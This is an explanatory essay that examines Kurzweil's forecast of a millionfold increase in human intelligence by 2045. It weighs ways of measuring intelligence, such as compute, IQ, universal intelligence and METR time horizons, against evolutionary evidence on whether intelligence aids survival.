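# Would a Millionfold Increase in Intelligence Be Good?

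## Who forecasts a millionfold increase in intelligence, and what is the dispute?

Ray Kurzweil, an American computer scientist and inventor, forecasts that people will connect their brains to computers and become about a million times more intelligent by 2045. He expects this to be very good for them. Many critics have disputed the date or the engineering. Others argue that even if the forecast came true, being far more intelligent would not necessarily be far better, because intelligence is one of many survival strategies that have evolved on Earth.

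### The forecast

Kurzweil is a principal researcher at Google whose earlier inventions include a machine that reads print aloud to blind people. He gave the date of 2045 in a 2005 bestseller, *The Singularity Is Near*, and repeated it in a sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He predicts that by 2029 a computer program will pass a strict version of the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with humans and try to tell which is which. Kurzweil would take this as the sign that AI has reached human level. During the 2030s, he expects people to begin connecting the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that does much of our abstract thinking, to computers in the cloud. The machine part of a person's mind would then supply thousands of times more capacity than the biological part, and by 2045 millions of times more.

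Kurzweil describes the hardware in *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of the book. He forecasts that in the late 2030s, robots the size of red blood cells will enter the brain through its capillaries and wirelessly connect its top layer to extra digital neurons. He calls the resulting expansion the Singularity, a metaphor from physics. Just as the known laws of physics break down at the centre of a black hole, people with today's intelligence cannot comprehend what lies beyond such a change.

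His wording varies. In an interview with the Observer, quoted at length in PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll 'expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045'*, he predicted a millionfold expansion of "intelligence" that would also "deepen our awareness and consciousness". The 2024 book refers to "millions of times the computational power" in one passage and to intelligence expanded "millions-fold" in another, though computing power and intelligence are not obviously the same quantity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter, quotes him giving a figure of "a billion fold" for 2045. PC Gamer's writer found the multiple too abstract to mean anything.

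Kurzweil has few doubts that the increase will be good once people have it. In his summary of the book, he writes that we will be "smarter, funnier, sexier, more creative". When people tell him they do not want this, he answers that they thought they did not want phones either. He does see dangers on the way to 2045. The book has a chapter called "Peril", and its introduction warns that if humanity fails to meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges, "our very survival is in question".

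His record as a forecaster gives some reason to take him seriously, though how much is debatable. *Machines of Loving Grace* credits him with predicting in 1990 that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, which happened in 1997. In 2010 he put his own accuracy at 86 percent, but some independent estimates were much lower. The dispute is about whether the results will be good, and a good record of predicting what machines will do is not evidence about that.

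### Our own intelligence, or a machine's

Kurzweil means an increase in our own intelligence. In his account, AI stops being a possible competitor and becomes an extension of ourselves. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science fiction author who popularised the idea of a singularity in 1993, wrote of "technological entities" with more than human intelligence, and Kurzweil later added the merger of humans with AI, as Kahn recounts in *Welcome to the singularity* (2026).

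Most of the current debate is about Vinge's kind of entity, a separate AI system. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed in July 2026 that the singularity had begun and predicted that it would be "hugely positive". Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. Kahn's evidence for such talk comes from AI systems, not enhanced people. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model on more than 370 outstanding problems.

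The merging half of the forecast is much further behind. Forlini (2026), in *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain*, counted about 26 people using the implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink and 15 using the device from its rival Synchron. No brain implant is on the US market yet. Neuralink's users all have severe disabilities, and the implant picks up signals from their neurons so that they can write messages or play video games without using their hands. It carries signals out of the brain but adds no layers to the neocortex. In September 2026, Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a startup that wants to send nanoparticles into the brain through the nose. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reported that Subsense was still experimenting on mice.

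Even on Kurzweil's schedule, machines pass the human level by 2029 and the nanorobots come in the late 2030s, so for most of a decade the greater intelligence would be in machines, not in people. Judging the forecast therefore means considering both people who become far more intelligent and people who live alongside machines far more intelligent than they are.

Some technologists recommend merging with technology as a defence. Musk argued in 2017 that humans would have to connect their brains to technology or end up "effectively useless, or like a pet". The same year Altman wrote that humanity could either serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or work out what a successful merge looks like. Torres, a critic of the whole project, quotes this in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026). This defensive case for merging differs from Kurzweil's, because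 someone who merges out of fear of being left behind need not think that greater intelligence is an improvement.

It is also unclear how far an enlarged mind would still be ours. If the machine part has a million times the capacity of the biological part, the brain a person was born with contributes about a millionth of the whole. Torres argues that people who uploaded their minds to computers, the most extreme form of merging, would be a new species. The philosopher Susan Schneider, in a passage reprinted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), warns that after too many changes the person who remains "may not even be you". Kurzweil replies in the same collection that expanding how we think is "the definition of humans". If Schneider is right, Kurzweil's future would look much like Vinge's.

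### Intelligence and three kinds of value

Intelligence, in the sense that matters most for this dispute, is the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of situations. This definition doesn't specify the goals, so a swindler can be as intelligent as a surgeon. It also leaves out consciousness, humour and sex appeal, which Kurzweil expects to grow along with intelligence. They may, but that needs a separate argument, and it would be a mistake to count them as benefits of intelligence without one.

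A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. Discussions of AI usually rank it as the highest of several levels. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper critical of this ranking, lists the levels as narrow AI, which performs a fixed set of tasks; artificial general intelligence, which is roughly as flexible as a human; and superintelligence. The term applies equally to a separate machine and to a human merged with one.

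The critics use two terms from biology. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped its bearers survive and reproduce in their environment. A lineage is a line of descent, which may be one species or a large group of related ones.

The word "good" causes most of the confusion, because it has at least three meanings here. A trait has survival value if it helps the organism or lineage that has it persist. Something has instrumental value if it is worth having as a means to something else, and intrinsic value if it is worth having for its own sake.

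A pastry cook's liking for sweetness presumably had survival value for her distant ancestors, because it drew them to ripe fruit when food was scarce. It has instrumental value for her because it helps her judge a custard and so earn her living. Her pleasure in a ripe peach also has intrinsic value if it is worth having whatever comes of it. If she changes jobs and lives in a town full of cheap sugar, her liking for sweetness no longer helps her earn a living and may well shorten her life, but the peach tastes as good as before.

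Kurzweil describes intelligence as an aid to survival, as a means to other goods and, more tentatively, as an end in itself. In *The Singularity is Nearer* he writes that brains "gave evolutionary advantages" to the animals that had them. He treats intelligence as a means when he promises cures for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. In *The technology of universal intelligence* (2003), an interviewer for What Is Enlightenment? asked him whether expanding human intelligence was an end in itself. He answered that intelligence would eventually fill our region of the universe, and added, "I suppose you could say that's an end in itself." Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. Evidence that intelligence cures diseases does not show that it helps a species last, and a species might last very well without having anything in its life worth wanting.

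### The two arguments

Stripped down, the case for a millionfold increase goes like this:

1. Intelligence produced most of what people prize, such as language, medicine, music and science.
2. More intelligence produces more of what people prize.
3. Therefore vastly more intelligence would be vastly better.

Kurzweil's argument starts from anatomy. In Worth's *Humanity Enhanced*, he says that the big forehead of *Homo sapiens* made room for more neocortex, which enabled the species to create language, music, art, science and technology. On Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, he says that only the limited size of the brain has held back further growth, and that if we connect it to the cloud, we can think "much deeper thoughts".

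This argument has some merit. As far as we know, no less intelligent species has made a vaccine or a symphony. But intelligence also produced nerve gas, which a list of things people prize leaves out. The argument depends even more on the claim that more intelligence produces more good things. That claim generalises from the difference between humans and other animals, or between one century's knowledge and the next, to a factor of a million, and nobody has observed anything in between. It also assumes that whoever has the extra intelligence will use it for things that people prize.

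The case against runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is a costly solution to particular problems that our ancestors faced.
2. What such a solution is worth depends on circumstances.
3. Therefore nothing follows about whether vastly more intelligence would be good.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), a paper on evolution and the ethics of AI, points out that horseshoe crabs have survived for more than 450 million years, roughly 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without anything like general intelligence. It finds that the other longest-surviving lineages also lack it. The paper grants that this does not prove general intelligence harms a lineage. Thick fur is a simpler example of a trait that is not always beneficial. It helps in the Arctic but is a burden in a desert, and nobody supposes that a bear would be better off with a million times more of it.

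A defender of Kurzweil could reply that fur helps only with cold, while intelligence, if it really is the ability to achieve goals across many kinds of situation, helps with whatever problems arise, including ones no ancestor ever met. Intelligence may have begun as a solution to particular problems and become far more general. Much of the disagreement is about how general it is, and whether an ability that helps with almost any goal is therefore good to have in almost any amount.

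Kurzweil claims that vastly more intelligence would be better, and his critics need only show that he has not established this. Someone could accept their whole case and still hope for the increase on other grounds. The critics also argue mostly from premises about survival value, and they would need a further step to reach conclusions about what is useful or good for its own sake.

Each of the questions below puts pressure on a different part of the two arguments.

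| Question | What it tests |
|---|---|
| What could "a million times more intelligent" mean? | Case for: whether "vastly more intelligence" describes anything definite |
| Has natural selection favoured intelligence? | Case against: that intelligence is a costly solution to particular problems |
| Does the evolutionary origin of intelligence count against its value? | Case against: the step from how intelligence arose to what it is worth now |
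| Is intelligence good for its own sake? | Case against: that its worth depends on circumstances |
| Would becoming far more intelligent be good for a person? | Case for: that more intelligence produces more of what people prize, when the intelligence is their own |
| What would far more intelligent machines do for people, and what would they endanger? | Case for: the same premise when the intelligence belongs to machines, with the harms counted too |
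| Does more intelligence bring better aims? | Case for: the assumption that extra intelligence will go towards things people prize |
| Should humanity welcome more intelligent successors? | Case for: whether "vastly better" has to mean better for human beings |

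## What could "a million times more intelligent" mean?

Kurzweil calculates increases in intelligence by counting computations. His calculation is in *The Singularity Is Near*, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs it step by step.

### Computations per second

1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second.
2. By 2030 the world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing.
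3. In the early 2030s, a thousand dollars will buy 10¹⁷ computations per second. A trillion dollars is a billion times a thousand dollars, so each year's new hardware will perform about 10²⁶ computations per second, as many as all human brains.
4. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars will buy 10²⁶ computations per second. Each year's new hardware will then perform 10³⁵, a billion times as many as all human brains.

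This is presumably the source of the "billion fold" that Kurzweil sometimes gives for 2045. That figure compares one year's production of hardware with the whole human species. The millions come from a different comparison in the 2024 book, between the machine and biological parts of one person's mind, so the two figures are not rival estimates.

At the prices projected in 2005, a millionfold increase is rather small. If eight billion human brains together perform 10²⁶ computations per second, each performs about 10¹⁶. A million times that is 10²², which would cost ten cents in the mid-2040s, so the price of hardware can't be what limits a person to a millionfold increase.

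AI Impacts found several gaps in the argument. It is unclear why the Singularity should wait until new hardware has a billion times humanity's computing power, when on Kurzweil's own figures machines would be adding as much computing power as all of humanity has every year from the early 2030s. Kurzweil answers that the earlier expansion would not be profound enough. The billionfold figure also counts only hardware, though he accepts that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" and that the software of intelligence matters even more. He expects brain research to supply the software in time, but he never compares the speed of that research with the speed of progress in hardware.

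Multiplying computation does not multiply ability by the same factor. A chess player has roughly 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that tried every line of play would need about 35 times the computation to look one move further ahead. A million times the computation would let it look about four moves further, two for each side. Real chess programs do much better because improved software lets them ignore most of the possible lines. Similarly, Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that if one of today's AI models matches another's results with a tenth of the computation, it would not necessarily be ten times as capable if it used as much as the other.

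### Why IQ doesn't help

IQ at least measures minds rather than hardware, and it began as a true ratio. The psychologist William Stern divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) explains that psychologists have since abandoned mental age, which never worked for adults. Modern tests rank people against others, then fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100.

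Saying that one thing is twice another requires a scale with a true zero. Two degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one degree, because zero Celsius is only the point where water freezes. IQ has no true zero either. If psychologists had set the average at 0 instead of 100, taking ratios of scores would make anyone slightly above average infinitely more intelligent than the average person. Lewis argues that even the differences between scores are conventional, because the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because the test designers chose to fit scores to a bell curve.

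The ranking also limits how high a score can go. With the standard deviation of 15 points usual in American tests, the highest scorer out of eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195, so a score of a hundred million is impossible.

AI researchers have built a similar index for machines, and it has the same problem. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmark scores into a single capabilities index. Epoch first scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2.7 and later scored the same model at 150, having changed only the scale.

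### A measure with a ceiling

Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure, partly because some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude. They started from informal definitions by psychologists and others, and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula for what they call universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

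The sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The terms are as follows:

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives its next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A game, a puzzle or a job could all be environments.
- E contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
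- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum, so simple environments count the most. Legg and Hutter intend this as a version of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

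No agent can score more than 1. V is never more than 1, so the score can't exceed the sum of the weights, which is at most 1. To see why the weights have this limit, imagine writing a program by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of producing a particular program of K bits is 2^(−K). On Legg and Hutter's reference computer, no valid program is the beginning of a longer one, so any series of tosses can produce at most one program. The chances for all the programs therefore can't add up to more than 1.

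So nothing can be a million times more intelligent than an agent that already scores more than one millionth. A person would pass that mark by earning the full reward in a single environment of 19 bits, because 2^(−19) is about two millionths. People probably pass it, but Legg and Hutter write that it is hard to tell how well a human would do without experiments.

The ceiling exists because Legg and Hutter capped the rewards to keep the totals finite. Another formula might not need a cap, but without one, the multiple would depend on how large each environment's rewards happened to be. Many goals also have ceilings of their own. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time, and a superintelligence can't improve on it.

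The choice of reference computer also affects the scores. Switching to a different one adds at most a fixed number of bits to any environment's complexity, and Legg and Hutter expect that number to be small for reasonable computers. But 20 extra bits would cut an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, so the ratio between two agents' scores could depend heavily on a technical choice that has nothing to do with either agent.

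Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a practical, approximate test and acknowledged that this was not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without it, the measure would need another rule for weighting environments.

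### Twenty doublings

One widely used measure of AI does have a true zero, so one score can be a multiple of another. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures how long a task an AI model can complete, where the length is the time the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each. METR fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the model's time horizon is the length at which the curve reaches 50 percent.

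METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks to the test. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 27 hours and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, which multiply the horizon by 1,048,576. That would take six years, or a little under seven if each doubling took four months. At the faster pace, the millionfold increase would arrive in late 2032, more than a decade before Kurzweil's date.

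The model would then have a time horizon of 27 million hours, equivalent to a task that would take a skilled person 13,500 years at 2,000 working hours a year. The task could not be a collection of small, separate jobs, because METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR could not time anyone on such a task, so the figure would have to come from estimates.

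METR's estimate of the doubling time looks fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10 percent. The horizons themselves were less reliable, since one kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling every 3.6 months, that would move the six-year date by only about four months. How long the trend will last is much less certain, and reanalysing past data can't settle it.

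A long time horizon on METR's tasks also doesn't amount to a general ability to achieve goals. The tasks are self-contained, most have clear criteria for success, and the people METR times are like new hires who don't know the project. The headline figure also allows the model to fail half the time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

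Judgment is harder to measure, and models seem to be weaker at it. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and graded philosophical arguments worse than people did, as Newsroom America reported.

Even for software, multiplying an AI's time horizon does not multiply its ability by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 of METR's tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

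Lewis suspects that the exponential curve reflects how people work more than how AI improves. As tasks get harder, the time a person needs grows exponentially, so steady gains in AI ability look exponential when measured by that time. On the older version of METR's test, solving another 6 percent of the tasks corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 20 doublings, or about a millionfold increase, would take a model from 0 to 120 percent of the tasks.

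Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. Lewis also points out that if the time horizon were proportional to capability, the step between the two would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5. The same measure gives odd results for people. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside contractors on tasks from METR's own code, presumably because they knew the code, but hardly anyone would call them ten times as intelligent.

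### Is there a single scale at all?

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, argues that the search for the right scale is misguided. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but they see no principled way to sort the huge number of possible goals and environments into types and decide how much each type should count. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, and an equally plausible formula might give it a very different score. They conclude that intelligence has a great many dimensions and that any single number for it is arbitrary. The technology writer Kevin Kelly had earlier used a similar argument against the idea of superhuman AI.

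If they are right that intelligence has no single scale, Kurzweil's forecast has a basic problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that a graph of exponentially growing intelligence needs such a scale for its vertical axis.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples show how much our idea of general intelligence depends on what humans are good at. People can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and a dolphin might rate us poorly on our performance in the deep sea. AI systems have a different pattern of strengths and weaknesses, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel call "strange intelligence". An image classifier can recognise objects in a huge range of photographs and then fail on one with changes too small for a person to see. They warn against concluding that a system lacks general ability because it made one silly mistake, or that it has any because it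 scored high on an IQ test.

The case against a single scale is weaker when comparing minds of the same kind. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Lewis notes that the same is true of AI models on benchmarks. So a single number can rank people, or AI models, among themselves reasonably well. It works much less well for comparing people with AI models, because the skills that correlate in people are not quite the same as those that correlate in AI models.

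Although intelligence has many dimensions, one mind can still be better than another on all of them. A mind that is at least as good as another at everything, and better at some things, ranks higher however we weight the different abilities. Even *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a paper sceptical about the benefits of such a mind, accepts that a mind could in principle be superlative in every dimension.

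How far one mind is ahead of another overall depends on how we weight their abilities. If a mind were twice as good as a person at recognising faces and a million times as good at arithmetic, and we could measure both on scales with a true zero, we could make it anything from twice to a million times as good overall by choosing the weights. It would be a million times as good under all weightings only if it were a million times as good at everything, which is impossible for any ability with a ceiling. For example, someone who already recognises 95 percent of the faces they should can't become even twice as good at it.

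Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument counts against the number in Kurzweil's forecast but not against superintelligence, which doesn't depend on any particular multiple. They still think superintelligence is unlikely, because they expect people to stay better at some things as long as AI has a different architecture from ours. This doesn't quite follow. A different design makes a different pattern of strengths likely, but a machine that is good enough overall could still be better than us at even its weakest tasks. A pocket calculator, for example, works nothing like a person doing sums but is better at all of them.

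The merged human Kurzweil has in mind might surpass ordinary people at everything more easily than a separate machine would. She would start with all the abilities of an ordinary person and add to them, so she would be worse at something only if the additions damaged an ability she already had.

### Three versions of the forecast

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that help clarify the forecast. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks far better, perhaps in the way that humans are better than other animals at language and planning.

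"A million times" has a clear meaning for speed. A person who thought a million times faster would get through a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. We can try to work out whether that would be good for her, and some of the drawbacks are easy to imagine. If a friend paused for one second in the middle of a sentence, it would feel to her like eleven and a half days. The rest of the world would not speed up with her, so a year-long medical trial would still take a year. It is less clear that she would be more intelligent. Lewis notes that when a company spends more on computing so that its AI model answers twice as fast, we don't normally say that the model has become smarter.

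The multiple is also clear for a collective, since we can count a million copies of an AI system. How much the copies could do would depend on whether the work can be divided among them, and they would tend to make the same mistakes. Their value to people would depend heavily on who directed them and what they worked on.

Quality is the form closest to the deeper thoughts Kurzweil promises, and the only one with no obvious unit to multiply. We can still ask whether it would be good to have, or to live alongside, a mind far better than any human's at nearly everything. Bostrom argued that any one of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the others, so once one existed, the rest might follow before long. To judge whether a millionfold increase would be good, it is therefore most useful to read it as a mind of far higher quality than ours, which may also be much faster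 or exist in many copies.

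## Has natural selection favoured intelligence?

Nobody has met a mind of far higher quality than ours, but animals differ enough in intelligence to show something about how much it has helped them survive so far. The human case looks impressive. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* estimates that there were perhaps a few hundred thousand people 70,000 years ago, and there are now more than eight billion. It is harder to tell whether intelligence helps species survive in general, because no other living species has nearly as much of it.

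### The debate between Mayr and Sagan

In 1995 the newsletter *The Bioastronomy News* published *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*, in which Mayr, a biologist, and Sagan, an astronomer, argued about whether it was worth listening for radio signals from other planets. That depends partly on how often evolution produces creatures that can build a radio telescope, so they also argued about whether natural selection favours intelligence.

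Mayr thought the search was hopeless. He went through the history of life and counted the lineages that had never become highly intelligent:

- Bacteria and their relatives had the planet to themselves for about two billion years. They split into perhaps 50 to 100 lineages, and none of them led to intelligence.
- Fungi and plants have produced millions of species, again without intelligence.
- Animals branched into 60 to 80 phyla, the largest groups of related animals. Only the chordates, which include all animals with backbones, led to high intelligence.
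- Among animals with backbones, only the mammals did so, and among about 24 orders of mammals, only the primates.

Mayr guessed that as many as 50 billion species had existed, of which one had founded a civilisation. He admitted that the total was speculative. He based it on 30 million living species and an average duration of 100,000 years for each. If there had always been 30 million species, the total since life began would be more than a trillion, so he must have assumed far fewer in the past.

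He could think of only two reasons for this. Either natural selection does not favour high intelligence, or high intelligence is extraordinarily difficult to acquire. He thought both had some merit. Millions of species get along fine without high intelligence, but it also seems to need a rare combination of circumstances. He cited the suggestion that our ancestors had to leave the trees completely before mothers had their arms free to carry babies who were helpless while their brains finished growing.

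Sagan agreed that evolution does not plan ahead and that nothing very like a human would evolve twice. But he was hoping to hear from any creature with a radio telescope, whatever its shape or chemistry. Each route to such a creature might be unlikely, but there might be so many routes that the total chance was substantial. He also claimed, more generally, that other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid". He thought the fossil record showed an overall trend towards intelligence.

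Mayr answered that if being smart were better, bacteria, fungi and plants should have become smart too. Sagan replied that single-celled organisms did become smart, because our ancient ancestors were single-celled. The astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver explained in *Paleontological Tests* (2007) that this misses Mayr's point. Mayr meant the branches that stayed single-celled after our own ancestors split off from them. Those bacteria have kept evolving for about three billion years without producing intelligence.

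Sagan replied more convincingly that Mayr's count of unintelligent species on Earth is evidence about other planets only if Earth is a fair guide to them. In that case, a typical inhabited planet has enormous numbers of species and produces an intelligent one well before its star dies, as Earth did with about five billion years of the Sun's life left. If one planet is too little to go on, Mayr's figure of one in 50 billion is worthless too.

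This is a good objection to Mayr's conclusion about aliens, but it gives Sagan no reason for optimism. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that on planets where intelligence fails to evolve, nobody is there to observe its absence. We would find ourselves on a planet with intelligent life whether such life arises on half of all inhabited planets or on one in a trillion.

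Mayr's count works better as a description of Earth, where it covers millions of lineages. Most of them lack intelligence, and many have thrived without it. Sagan's principle is compatible with that, because he said "other things being equal", and they seldom are. A sponge spends most of its life in one place, filtering food from the water that flows through it. A brain would use energy and help it do little that it doesn't already do. So whether it is better to be smart depends on what an animal can do with a brain and what it gives up to have one.

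### The elephant's nose

Sagan's evidence for the trend in the fossils came mainly from Harry Jerison, who measured the skulls of living and extinct animals. Jerison compared species by their encephalisation quotient, which is brain weight adjusted for body size. An average living mammal scores 1. On a graph of the quotient over the past 200 million years, the line leading to humans climbs steeply.

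Lineweaver objects that a graph like Jerison's would show a climb for almost any trait chosen because some living species has an extreme amount of it, since that species' ancestors will almost always have had less. Elephants, for example, have longer noses than their living relatives, so Lineweaver graphed a "nasalization quotient", nose length relative to body length, over the same 200 million years. It climbs just as impressively towards the elephant, but nobody concludes that evolution tends towards long noses. Applying the same method to the part of the human brain that handles smell, which is extremely small, would suggest that evolution tends to shrink it.

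The nose graph is only a rough illustration, as Lineweaver says, but his argument doesn't depend on exact measurements. He points out that some lines on Jerison's graph stand for a single species and others for thousands. Most lineages that split from ours kept brains of about the same relative size.

A few lineages did evolve larger brains. Birds and humans last shared an ancestor about 310 million years ago, with an encephalisation quotient below 0.1, and birds have since reached about 0.8. Dolphins, hoofed mammals and carnivores also evolved larger brains after their ancestors split from ours. Lineweaver doubts that these cases are independent, because the common ancestors already had heads, small brains and a shared set of genes for modifying them. That is a good reason not to expect the same thing on other planets, but it is less convincing as evidence that selection on Earth did not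 favour intelligence. Shared genes can explain how brains grew in several lineages, but not why the animals with larger brains left more descendants.

More modest intelligence has evolved several times. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) lists tool use in crows as well as apes. Wolves, dogs, monkeys and apes can follow another animal's gaze. The most striking case is the octopus, which uses tools even though its last common ancestor with mammals was presumably a tiny, unintelligent marine worm. One comparative survey the paper cites found no higher mental ability in humans without some precursor in other animals.

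Lineweaver replies that none of these animals is about to build a radio telescope. Dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years, but they live underwater and have no hands. Both sides can be right if intelligence comes in degrees. Selection has repeatedly favoured somewhat more intelligence but, as far as we know, has produced human-level intelligence only once.

### Why is there only one species like us?

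High intelligence may be rare because selection does not favour it, which would count against its survival value, or merely because it is hard to evolve, in which case its rarity would not show how useful it is. Yudkowsky gives the example of the freely rotating wheel, which is highly efficient but has evolved only a handful of times, including in a molecule that makes the fuel for our cells. Half a wheel is no use, and natural selection cannot work towards a finished one. Image-forming eyes, by contrast, may have evolved about 40 times, since even a crude eye helps.

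Mills and colleagues describe two more ways a trait can end up in only one lineage even if it is useful and not improbable. Other lineages may have evolved it and died out, leaving little or no trace. Or the first species to evolve it may have stopped others from doing so, by occupying the niche or changing the environment. They suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives and that our species then drove the others to extinction. Researchers still dispute whether we did this to the Neanderthals.

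Sagan made a similar point about civilisations. Only one has developed radio, but the Aztecs might have developed it within centuries or millennia if Europeans had not destroyed their civilisation. Such possibilities are hard to test because the competitors are gone.

Yudkowsky even takes the fact that only humans reached our level of intelligence as a sign that intelligence brought large advantages. If each further improvement had brought a smaller advantage than the last, he argues, other species should have had time to nearly catch up with us, just as millions of species are poisonous. This argument is weaker if our ancestors eliminated the species that were catching up. Still, it shows that the same fact can support opposite conclusions, and that counting the lineages that evolved high intelligence cannot decide between them.

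### Old lineages and young species

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* uses a different measure of success, which is how long a lineage lasts. Besides the horseshoe crabs, its record-holders include some very old groups:

- Cyanobacteria, the microbes that put oxygen into the atmosphere, have lived for between 2.7 and 3.5 billion years.
- Nautiloids, a group of shelled relatives of the octopus, go back about 500 million years.
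- Sharks have lasted for more than 400 million years.
- Crocodilians have lasted for about 250 million years.

*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. The paper argues that persistence is a fair measure because, unlike technology or culture, it doesn't favour what intelligent animals happen to be good at. It also considers total mass, of which plants make up the most, followed by bacteria, while humans make up very little.

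The comparison has several weaknesses as evidence that intelligence shortens a lineage's life.

The paper compares one species, ours, with whole groups of species. Its figure of 1,500 times as long comes from dividing the age of horseshoe crabs as a group, 450 million years, by the age of our species, but no single species of horseshoe crab has lived that long. If we compare groups, ours, the mammals, is more than 200 million years old by Mayr's reckoning. If we compare species, ours has already lasted three times as long as Mayr's average of 100,000 years, though he thought that widespread species often last for millions.

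Human-level intelligence also appeared only 300,000 years ago, so it could not have lasted for 450 million years, however useful it was. The paper acknowledges that it is too early to draw conclusions, and suggests that another 100 million years of human survival would begin to count as evidence.

The old lineages alive today are also an unrepresentative sample, because they are the ones that survived. Trilobites had no more general intelligence than horseshoe crabs, and they died out about 250 million years ago. Nearly every other unintelligent lineage has died out too. The paper acknowledges this survivorship bias but replies that at least some unintelligent lineages have lasted extraordinarily long, while no generally intelligent one has. To learn whether intelligence helps, though, we would need to know how often lineages of each kind die out in a given period, and we can't work that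 out with only one generally intelligent species to study.

### What mass extinctions can tell us

A better test would be to see which animals survive a catastrophe. An asteroid struck Earth 66 million years ago and wiped out about 76 percent of species, including all the dinosaurs except birds. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* reports that the survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to live in burrows or in water. An earlier disaster, 252 million years ago, killed about 81 percent of marine species and 70 percent of land vertebrate species, and again small, adaptable animals did best. In mass extinctions generally, the most widespread groups were the most likely to survive.

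Brainpower does not appear among the factors in these studies, and the paper calls its absence from one such list "independently telling". But if nobody compared the brains of victims and survivors, the lack of a result is not evidence that brains made no difference. Brain size is harder to study than body size or range, which researchers can estimate from ordinary fossils. Estimating it requires a well-preserved skull, and clams and corals, which make up much of the fossil record, have no skulls.

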